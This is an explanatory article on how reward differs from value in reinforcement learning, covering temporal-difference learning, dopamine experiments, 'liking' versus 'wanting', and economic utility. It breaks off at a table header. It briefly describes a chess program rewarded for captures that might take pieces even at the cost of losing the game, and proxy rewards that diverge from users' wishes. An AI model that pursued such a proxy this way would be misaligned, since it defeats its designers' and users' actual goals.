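# Confusing reward with value in human motivation

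## Reward and value: two quantities that are easy to confuse

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do from the consequences of its actions. It describes how good a situation is with two numbers: reward, which is a score for what is happening now, and value, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have borrowed both terms to describe human motivation, and so have engineers who build machines that learn what people want. Because the two numbers have the same units and apply to the same situations, and choices mostly follow value, an observer watching someone choose can easily mistake a value for a reward.

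*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the problem with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from this choice whether she doesn't care for sweet food and enjoys vegetables more, or dislikes vegetables but eats them because she wants to be healthy and believes they will help.

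They call for different help, though. If Alice likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she likes ice cream and eats vegetables only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Vegetables are a terminal goal for the Alice who likes the taste, because she wants them for their own sake, and an instrumental goal for the Alice who is thinking of her health, because she wants them for what they lead to. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) treat confusing reward with value as the same mistake as confusing terminal goals with instrumental ones. That is nearly right, but the formulas show where it needs a qualification.

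### The definitions

The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which includes everything about the past that affects the future, and picks an action *a*. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the agent's behavior.

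The reward function r(s,a) gives the reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s*. (Some authors attach reward to the state alone and write r(s).) The return adds up the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later ones shrunk:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

This shrinking is called discounting, and the discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than an equal one counts about a third as much.

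Value is the return that the agent can expect. It comes in two versions, one for states and one for actions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

In words, V is how much discounted reward lies ahead if the agent starts in this state and goes on behaving according to π. Q is the same forecast with the first action fixed in advance. A star in place of π means that the agent behaves as well as possible, so V\*(s) is simply the Q\* of the best action available in *s*. The gap between an action and that best action is the advantage:

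$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes optimal advantage as the amount by which an action lowers the expected return compared with acting optimally. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one.

A further identity connects the reward function to the value functions. Here *s'* is the state that comes next:

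$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

The value of an action includes its own reward plus a forecast of the rewards that follow, so reward and value match terminal and instrumental goals only imperfectly. If Alice enjoys vegetables and they do her good, eating them has a high value for both reasons, so a high value doesn't show that something is merely a means. But an action can also have a high value with no reward of its own. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be worthwhile in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because there is no coffee without it.

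Sutton and Barto write that reward indicates "what is good in an immediate sense", whereas a value function specifies "what is good in the long run". In people, they say, rewards are somewhat like pleasure and pain, and values are like "a more refined and farsighted judgment of how pleased or displeased we are" with the state of our surroundings. The comparison with pleasure and pain is a loose one, and Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward relates to them in a public discussion in 2023, according to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

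Sutton and Barto also call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict, and the only point of estimating values is to get more reward. But values guide decisions: "We seek actions that bring about states of highest value, not highest reward".

### An example with numbers

Suppose a person has a bad tooth. Visiting the dentist causes 5 units of discomfort today and none after that. Skipping the visit causes no discomfort today but 3 units on each of the next three days, after which the pain stops by itself. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 per day.

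| | Today | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dentist | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Skip the visit | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | about −7.3 |

The return from skipping is 0 − 3(0.9) − 3(0.81) − 3(0.729), or −7.317. Today's reward is 5 higher for skipping, but the value of going to the dentist is about 2.3 higher, so a sensible person who dislikes the drill goes anyway. The advantage of going is 0 and that of skipping is about −2.3.

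The better choice also depends on the discount factor. Skipping becomes better when γ falls below about 0.73; at γ = 0.5, its return is only about −2.6. Two people can agree on how unpleasant the drill and the toothache are and still disagree about whether to go, because one gives less weight to the rest of the week.

Value also depends on what the agent will do later, which the dental example doesn't show because there is nothing left to decide after today. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A gives a reward of 10 but puts the agent where random moves will probably take it into the edge. Leaving square B gives a reward of 5 and puts the agent somewhere safer. With γ at 0.9, if the agent moves at random, the value of A is 8.8, which is less than its reward, and the value of B is 5.3,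 slightly more than its reward. If the agent moves optimally, the rewards are still 10 and 5, but the values are 24.4 and 19.4.

### Beliefs, circumstances and mistakes

The textbook formulas compute expectations from the true probabilities of what happens next. People don't know those probabilities, so the values that guide them rest on their beliefs. Somebody who thinks there is an even chance that the tooth will settle down overnight expects about −3.7 from skipping, and so stays at home, although the drill would hurt them no more than it would hurt anybody else.

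Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make the same point with a robot on a grid. Two viewers want only for the robot to reach a treasure quickly. One believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and is glad to see it step left. The other thinks the left side is a dead end and prefers a different path. The reward function expresses the goal they share, and the value function reflects their disagreement about how the grid works. If the grid does not wrap around, the first viewer has misjudged the value of stepping left, even though the goal is sound.

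Value changes with circumstances, even for a person whose beliefs are all correct. If a café opens downstairs, grinding beans at home loses most of its value, although coffee tastes as good as before. If a pharmacist starts selling drops that end a toothache after one day, the return from skipping the dentist rises from −7.3 to −2.7 and skipping becomes the better choice, but the reward for a day of toothache is still −3. Chess is the clearest case because everybody knows the goal. Van Roy defines the reward as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all the others. Capturing the opponent's queen usually has high value, but if it lets the opponent checkmate on the next move, its value is very low, even though the reward for the capture is 0 in both cases.

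A value estimate is a prediction, so later events can show it to be wrong. The person who was sure that the tooth would settle, and then had three days of pain, had estimated the return from skipping at 0 when it was −7.3. A reward of −3 for a day of toothache isn't a prediction, so later events can't show it to be wrong. Sutton and Barto say that the environment basically hands the agent its rewards, whereas values "must be estimated and re-estimated" over a lifetime of observations. The brain seems to re-estimate values in a similar way, with the help of dopamine.

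Statements about reward can still be wrong. A person can misremember how bad the drill was. An engineer can give a machine a reward function that differs from what its users want, which is called a proxy reward. But these are errors in somebody's record of a reward. The reward itself has no further quantity to match, because in the formal model it defines what counts as doing well.

Human goals may not fit this model. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single received number. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents a mathematical result that an ordinary reward function can represent a person's preferences among policies if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require consistency in choices between gambles, and the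 fifth ties the treatment of delay to the discount factor. Real people may well violate some of these. The distinction between what is good now and what one expects later would still hold, but describing a person as having a reward function is an idealization.

### Other things called "value"

When people talk about their values, they usually mean standards they think they ought to live up to, such as honesty or loyalty. V(s), by contrast, is a forecast about one state, and it may change within hours. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) distinguishes values in the moral sense from mere preferences, and criticizes common training methods for collapsing both into a single reward signal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

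The terminology gets more confusing when researchers formalize moral values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each of a person's values its own reward function, so a "value" in that paper corresponds to reward. Seth Herd suggests instead, in the post *Human preferences as RL critic values*, that the word as applied to humans may mean almost exactly what it means in reinforcement learning, an estimate of discounted future reward. This is a hypothesis about human psychology, and the shared word is not evidence for it.

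Subjective value is a more useful term for people. It means how good an option seems to someone once they have counted its predicted long-term effects, and it is the human counterpart of V and Q. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes choices, infer it from what people pick. Haas reports, for example, that the same sum of money has less subjective value when it comes with a demanding mental task.

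### Two ways to get it wrong

One mistake is to treat a predicted benefit as a basic liking. An assistant makes this mistake if it keeps serving Alice vegetables when she can't stand them. A chess program's designer makes it by rewarding the program for taking pieces because strong players take them. Sutton and Barto warn that such a program might find a way to capture pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". The mistake is easy to make because ordinary choices often depend on predictions. Marklund and colleagues point out that a choice between two cars may depend on how well each will age, and they call it conflation when a reward function includes value in this way.

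The confusion is also natural because a good value function summarizes expected future reward in a single, immediately available number. Sutton and Barto consider this its great merit, because an agent that knows V\* can look one step ahead, pick whatever scores best, and still act optimally over the long run. Similarly, a person with well-trained judgment may find that the salad just looks better, without thinking about health. An observer would see the immediate attraction but could easily miss the prediction behind it, and perhaps the person would too.

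The opposite mistake is to take a momentary pleasure for what a person wants overall. An assistant that scored Alice's facial expressions instead of following her orders might fill the freezer with ordinary ice cream, although she had already weighed the taste against her health and decided against it. A reader of Herd's post gave the harsher example of heroin, which would greatly excite the reader's reward system, "and yet saying I prefer heroin is wrong". Herd replied that the refusal already reflects a prediction of the life that would follow, including stealing and scrounging for the next dose. On that account, the high would be as rewarding as its reputation suggests, but the value of going out to find heroin would still be very low.

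## How the brain learns to predict reward

An agent that knows the value of every situation can choose well, but it has to learn those values first. One way is to note each situation, add up all the rewards that follow, and compare the total with its forecast. A rat using this method in a maze would have to remember every turn until it reached the food or a dead end, and it couldn't correct any forecast before then. In the early 1980s, Sutton and Barto introduced a quicker method to psychology called temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects each forecast as soon as it has the next one.

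### Correcting one forecast with the next

Suppose that an agent in state *s* expects a return of V(s). It moves to a new state *s'* and collects a reward *r* on the way. It now knows a little more about how good *s* was, because it has one real reward in hand and a fresh forecast for the rest. The reward prediction error, δ, is the difference between this improved estimate and the old one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

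A positive error means that things have gone better than predicted, and a negative error means that they have gone worse. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. Once the estimates are right, the errors average zero.

Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a light and then gets a squirt of juice. The juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1. The value of waiting between trials is held at 0, a simplification that matters later. Each trial can produce two prediction errors. When the light comes on, the monkey moves from waiting to a state worth V(light) and gets no reward, so the error is V(light). When the juice arrives, the reward is 1 and the trial ends, so the error is 1 − V(light).

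| Trial | Light's value before | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

Over repeated trials, the error shifts from the juice to the light, while the reward stays at 1 for the juice and 0 for the light. The errors at the light and the juice add up to 1 on each trial with juice. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fifth trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 − 0.9375 = −0.9375, and the light's value falls by half, to about 0.47.

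If a tone comes before the light, the tone's value stays at 0 on the first trial because the light has no value yet. On the second trial the light is worth 0.5 when it appears, so the error is 0.5 and the tone's value rises to 0.25. On the third trial the tone's value reaches 0.5. Juice never directly follows the tone, which gains its value from the monkey's estimate of the light's value. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it lets value spread backward along a chain of events of any length.

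Learning from errors also explains blocking, which *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) cites as evidence for the idea. If food regularly follows a light, a rat comes to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The sound and the food occur together many times, but the light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

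### What dopamine neurons respond to

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into large parts of the brain, including the striatum, which helps to select actions. Schultz and colleagues compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and no signal in between marked the time.

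These responses match the errors in the table. The error appears first at the juice, then at the light, and is negative if the juice doesn't come. The responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons and were similar for juice and a piece of apple. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth didn't produce such bursts. When a trained monkey got its juice half a second early or late, the burst at the juice came back, so the prediction included the time as well as the amount.

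In 2003 Schultz's laboratory tested whether the sizes of the bursts also matched the prediction error. Two monkeys learned that different pictures meant different chances of juice two seconds later (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). If the chance is *p* and the juice is worth 1, the error should be *p* at the picture, 1 − *p* if the juice comes and −*p* if it doesn't. Across 188 neurons, the burst at the picture grew with *p* and the burst at the juice shrank, with little or no response to the juice at 100%. The decline in the juice response closely followed a straight line in both monkeys (r² of 0.97 and 0.92). The dips after missing juice tended to deepen as *p* rose, but that trend was weaker, perhaps because the neurons fire only two or three times a second at rest, so their firing can't drop much.

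The experiment also found a response that the formula doesn't describe. Some neurons gradually fired faster between the picture and the moment when juice might come. This increase was largest when the chance of juice was 50%, where the outcome was least certain, and absent when the chance was 0 or 100%. The experimenters concluded that dopamine neurons carry information about uncertainty as well as prediction errors.

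### Why "the reward signal" is a misleading name

Scientific American's *Dopamine* quotes Nora Volkow, the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, who says that dopamine's function is "much more nuanced" than its popular description as the brain's pleasure chemical. The more technical term "the reward signal" is also misleading, because it confuses reward with value. In the trained monkey, the neurons fire at the light but hardly respond to the juice, which provides all the reward. At the light, *r* is 0, so the whole error comes from a rise in predicted value. Somebody who used bursts of dopamine to find out what the monkey enjoys would wrongly conclude that it enjoys the light and not the juice.

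Brief bursts of dopamine don't measure value either. While the monkey waits for juice it is sure to get, its expected return is high, but the prediction error is zero. The burst matches the reward only when the reward is a complete surprise, so someone who looked only at the first trial could mistake the burst for a reward signal. Even Schultz and colleagues use the words loosely, defining reward as "the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object". Whether a burst feels good is a separate question, which psychologists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" have discussed at length.

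### Stored values and planned values

Temporal-difference learning leaves the agent with stored values, which are quick to look up but hold no record of why the light was worth anything. Suppose the juice goes sour while the light is off. The light's stored value stays close to 1 and starts to fall only when the monkey sees the light again and gets sour juice.

An agent can also compute a value by planning. If it knows that the light leads to juice, it can imagine the juice, judge how good it would taste now, and work out the light's current value before the light comes on again. This takes more time and effort. Researchers call the first method model-free and planning model-based, because planning needs a model of what leads to what.

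Both methods can produce the same behavior as long as nothing changes, so psychologists tell them apart by changing how good the outcome is. Sutton and Barto describe the classic outcome-devaluation experiment, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which made them sick. After a few rounds, these rats refused the pellets. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

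The test works because no pellets arrived in the last step, so the rats couldn't learn from experience that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats that had been sick still pressed less from the start. Rats with only a stored value for pressing should have started out as eagerly as before, so these rats must have combined the knowledge that the lever gives pellets with the knowledge that the pellets are now bad.

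Adams later showed that practice can change this. Rats that had pressed a lever 100 times for pellets pressed less after they learned to avoid the pellets, but rats that had pressed 500 times kept pressing about as much as before. Their pressing would naturally lead an observer to think, wrongly, that they still wanted the pellets.

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty ran a human version in 2009. Hungry volunteers pressed buttons to earn M&M's or corn chips, then ate one of the two snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without any snacks, people who had trained on a single day pressed less for the snack they had eaten, while people who had trained over three days kept pressing for it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through long training, two of which tried to repeat the 2009 result. People clearly can adjust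 their choices to what an outcome is worth to them now, but the evidence that repetition alone makes them stop doing so is much weaker than it is for rats.

People also seem to use both methods at once. In an experiment that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011, 17 volunteers chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second pair of symbols 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time, and a choice from the second pair could win money. If a volunteer won after one of the rarer transitions, the stored value of their first symbol would rise, which would favor choosing it again. Planning would favor switching, because the other symbol leads to the winning pair more often. The volunteers' choices showed a mix of both patterns, and so did the prediction errors that the researchers measured in the striatum.

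### The case against values in the brain

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled pellets may have stored a high value for pressing, or it may have only a strong tendency to press. Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that much of human and animal choice can be explained either way, and that the brain may not compute the values that economists infer from choices.

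They argue against "value" only in a narrow sense, the worth of a single item on a common scale where an orange, an hour of free time and a sum of money would each have a number. They point out that this corresponds to reward (R) in reinforcement learning, not to the sum of future rewards (V).

People can often choose without scoring each option on a common scale. Someone looking for an apartment can compare rents first and go on to the next feature only if neither apartment is clearly better. Shortcuts of this kind reproduce many known oddities of human choice. The neural evidence for a common scale is also less direct than it looks. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, fire more for options that a monkey prefers. But in an early study, the response to the same option was low when the alternative was better and high when it was worse, so the neurons seemed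 to follow a ranking of the options on offer. If they encode amounts on a common scale, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tested this.

They propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. In what computer scientists call an actor-critic design, a critic learns the values of states and uses them to compute prediction errors. A separate actor makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. That policy gets the most juice possible, but you can't tell from the weights that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

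A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv cite, is consistent with this account. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one, which they had learned to favor in its original pair, even though it was now the worse choice.

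Hayden and Niv's argument leaves much of reinforcement learning intact. An actor-critic system still needs the value of a state, V(s), to compute its errors. It also has to add up different kinds of reward, and Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning presupposes a common scale for doing so. Their argument mainly challenges the idea that the brain assigns a value to each option. If they are right, the subjective value of an orange may often be a number that an economist fits to a person's choices, with nothing in the person's head that corresponds to it.

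### The dispute over dopamine

Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine carries a temporal-difference error. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* reviews the objections. Some dopamine neurons respond to movements, sights or threats. One group proposes that dopamine tracks novelty, and another that it sets how fast an animal learns. Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues keep the prediction-error account but suggest that each neuron receives only part of the brain's information, so it signals errors about only that part.

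The most developed rival to temporal-difference learning is "adjusted net contingency for causal relations" (ANCCR), which Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues proposed in 2022. In temporal-difference learning, an animal predicts forward from a cue to a reward. According to ANCCR, the animal looks back when a reward arrives, judges whether the cue came before it more often than chance would explain, and uses Bayes' rule to turn that into a forward prediction. On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. "Reward signal" would still be an inaccurate name, since a cue that predicts reward also becomes such an event.

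In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice to learn that an odor meant a 75% chance of water. Some of the mice then got extra water between trials without warning, while others got the same extra water after a second odor. The first odor still meant a 75% chance of water in both groups, but the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to it, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the other group, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell much less.

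The error at a cue is γV(cue) − V(waiting), which the juice example simplified by setting the value of waiting to 0. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the cue is less of an improvement. If an odor always announces the extra water, waiting never leads straight to a drink, so its value rises less. ANCCR predicts about the same drop in both groups, and none of the 21,000 combinations of settings that Qian and colleagues tried reproduced the difference. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue, interpreted the results as reaffirming temporal-difference learning.

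But the success depended on how the model represented the time between trials. A simple version that treated this time as empty predicted no change in either group. Namboodiri has complained about this freedom, telling The Transmitter that with the right inputs the theory "could literally fit everything". His side's explanation also adds an assumption. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice may treat two odors that come before the same water as partly the same cue, which would protect the first odor's association with water when the second odor announces the extra water.

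*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) reports a result that is harder for the standard theory to explain. Mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. They needed 94 trials on average to learn what the tone meant when trials were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart. The total time was about the same, so nine out of ten trials in the first group had in effect taught the mice nothing. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer trials when they were further apart, 3.6 instead of 36. The formula V(s) + αδ gives no reason to expect this. A modeler has to add a rule making α proportional to the time between rewards, whereas in ANCCR the rule follows from learning at the moment of reward.

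Burke's team also looked at missing rewards. In the juice example, the error is V(light) when the light comes on and −V(light) when the juice fails to come, so the burst and the dip should develop together. But in mice that got sugar water on only half the trials, the burst at the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a modified temporal-difference model, in which animals learn that a cue predicts a reward before they learn when the reward will come, might explain the delay.

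Both sides also claim to explain "ramps", in which dopamine climbs steadily as an animal gets closer to a reward. Some researchers have read ramps as a signal of value, because they look more like value than like an error in predicting it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that ramps depend on the time between trials and argues that ANCCR explains this most simply. In *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, Priestley and Akam (2026) instead explain ramps as prediction errors shaped by planning. They propose that planned values enter the target, r + γV(s'), but not the earlier prediction, V(s), that is subtracted from it. Whenever planning predicts more reward than the stored value does, this pushes the error upward. If they are right, people and animals can also train their stored values partly on outcomes they have only imagined.

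The best recent evidence for the standard theory comes from the wiring between the striatum and dopamine neurons. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate D1 neurons, a class of neurons in the striatum, in untrained mice. The dopamine neurons responded with a quick burst of activity, then a delayed drop. The delayed drop subtracts the D1 neurons' activity a moment earlier from their current activity, which gives roughly γV(s') − V(s) if that activity represents value. The balance between the burst and the drop would then set the discount factor γ. Because the mice were untrained, the result doesn't depend on a modeler's choice of how the mice represent the task.

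The finding hasn't ended the dispute. Namboodiri told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that it doesn't "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves computing a difference between the current state and the previous one. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, says that not all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine. As of mid-2026 there is good evidence that the circuit can compute such an error, but the standard theory doesn't naturally explain why mice learn so much more from each reward when rewards are rare. The other term in the formula, *r*, is understood even less well. According to Daw, it remains unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth.

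## When pleasure, desire and long-run judgement disagree

The formula for the prediction error takes the reward, *r*, as given. In animals and people, the obvious candidate for *r* is pleasure, and in the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced it. The psychologist Kent Berridge agreed, so he expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. But in his experiments they still enjoyed it, as Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, and he came to treat pleasure and desire as separate processes in the brain.

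### Measuring "liking" and "wanting"

Rats lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies, apes and monkeys make similar faces. Berridge counts these reactions to measure "liking", the pleasurable impact of a reward. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts, and researchers measure it by how eagerly an animal approaches, works or eats. The quotation marks mean that both terms refer to processes an observer can detect in behavior, whether or not the animal consciously feels anything.

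Experimenters can measure "liking" separately from "wanting" by putting sugar water straight into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to want it first. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they made normal "liking" faces when sugar water reached their tongues. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Conversely, when Berridge and a colleague used an electrode to stimulate the dopamine system, rats ate avidly without "liking" the food any more than before.

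Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, can change both desire and pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes injections of an opioid drug into the nucleus accumbens of rats, a part of the striatum that receives a lot of dopamine. In one spot of about a cubic millimeter, the drug tripled "liking" reactions to sugar. In a spot further back it reduced them, and elsewhere in the region it left them unchanged. But injections anywhere in the region made the rats eat two to eight times as much. An opioid can therefore increase eating while making sugar less pleasant, so it is too simple to assign desire to dopamine and pleasure to opioids.

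Researchers disagree about whether a rat's face shows a feeling, but people can report what they feel, and the results are similar. According to Berridge, drugs that block dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want more food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of how much they like it. L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, doesn't increase ratings of pleasure. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and 15% or more of the patients who take them start to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and the compulsion typically fades when doctors reduce the dose.

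### A disgusting cue that becomes attractive

An experiment with salt shows that even if "liking" is treated as reward, "wanting" must be something other than the stored value that an animal learns from it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. (This is Mike Robinson; the Robinson who studies addiction with Berridge is Terry.) When the first lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats didn't need to press anything.

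The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. None had ever been short of salt, because laboratory food contains plenty. After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency. The next day, they presented the salt lever again, without any salt.

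The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pushed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them excitable. More than 80% of them made "liking" faces toward the end of the salt lever's appearances. They tasted the salt again only after this, and their "liking" reactions to it were 40 times higher than on any previous day. Once the rats had recovered from the deficiency, the salt lever became partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

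A stored value can't produce this. Suppose the salt is worth −1 and training has brought the lever's value to −1. Like the light's value when the juice went sour, the lever's value doesn't change until the rat meets the lever again, so the rat should avoid it. If the lever kept appearing without salt, its value would rise toward 0, but it could become positive only after the rat had tasted salt and found it good. The textbook model allows a modeler to count "lever while short of salt" as a new state, but then the rat would have no stored value for it.

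What does work is to learn what a cue predicts separately from how much that outcome is worth at the moment. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn one value for each type of reward, such as salt or sugar, and weight each by the body's current need for it, *m*:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

If the lever predicts one unit of salt, V for salt is 1. If *m* for salt is −1 in a healthy rat and 1 in a deficient one, the lever's total value jumps from −1 to 1 as soon as the need changes, without any relearning. In simulations this model reproduced the rats' behavior, whereas a standard temporal-difference learner kept avoiding the salt lever. The model has to assume that the brain has a built-in channel for salt. Weighting by need would also explain why, in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024),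 rats' dopamine response to a food cue fell soon after they had eaten their fill, without any new pairing of cue and food.

Mike Robinson and Berridge prefer the 2009 model in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adjusts a cue's learned value using a factor κ that reflects the current state of the brain and body. It adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value, so κ = 1 changes nothing, while a κ of about 7.4 turns a value of −1 into 1. But adding the same amount to every cue's value would have made the third lever attractive too. Their explanation therefore also depends on the salt lever reminding the rat of saltiness, which its brain now treats as good because its body lacks salt.

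Planning could give the same result if the rat imagines the salt and its body evaluates the imagined taste. It fails if the rat only recalls how good salt was in the past, since salt had always been disgusting. The successor representation, another method, stores which states tend to follow which, so an agent can compute new values immediately when given new rewards. Millidge and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their model on a navigation task but needed more memory. With either method, the rat still needs a source for the information that salt is now good.

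That information is probably innate. The post *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* proposes that rats learn to predict salt, while hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine whether salt is good right now. It contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the experimenters later tested the rats thirsty instead of hungry, only those that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever.

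The post's explanation is that these circuits respond mainly to what is about to happen. Salt arrived the moment the salt lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he neared the stalls.

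Dopamine's role in the salt result is less certain. In a separate group of rats, the salt lever and the deficiency together raised a marker of neural activity more than the deficiency alone did, including in the area that contains dopamine neurons. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. In *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption*, stimulating dopamine neurons made salt-deficient mice eat less of a salty jelly. These results make it harder to argue that dopamine sets the strength of desire in general, but they don't refute Robinson and Berridge's explanation, because eating salt is different from pursuing a cue for it.

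### Experienced utility and decision utility

Economists have had a similar problem with the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham used it in the eighteenth century to mean pleasure and pain, but most modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first experienced utility and the second decision utility. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

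They distinguish several further terms, which correspond roughly to those of reinforcement learning.

| Term | What it measures | Closest match | Where the match fails |
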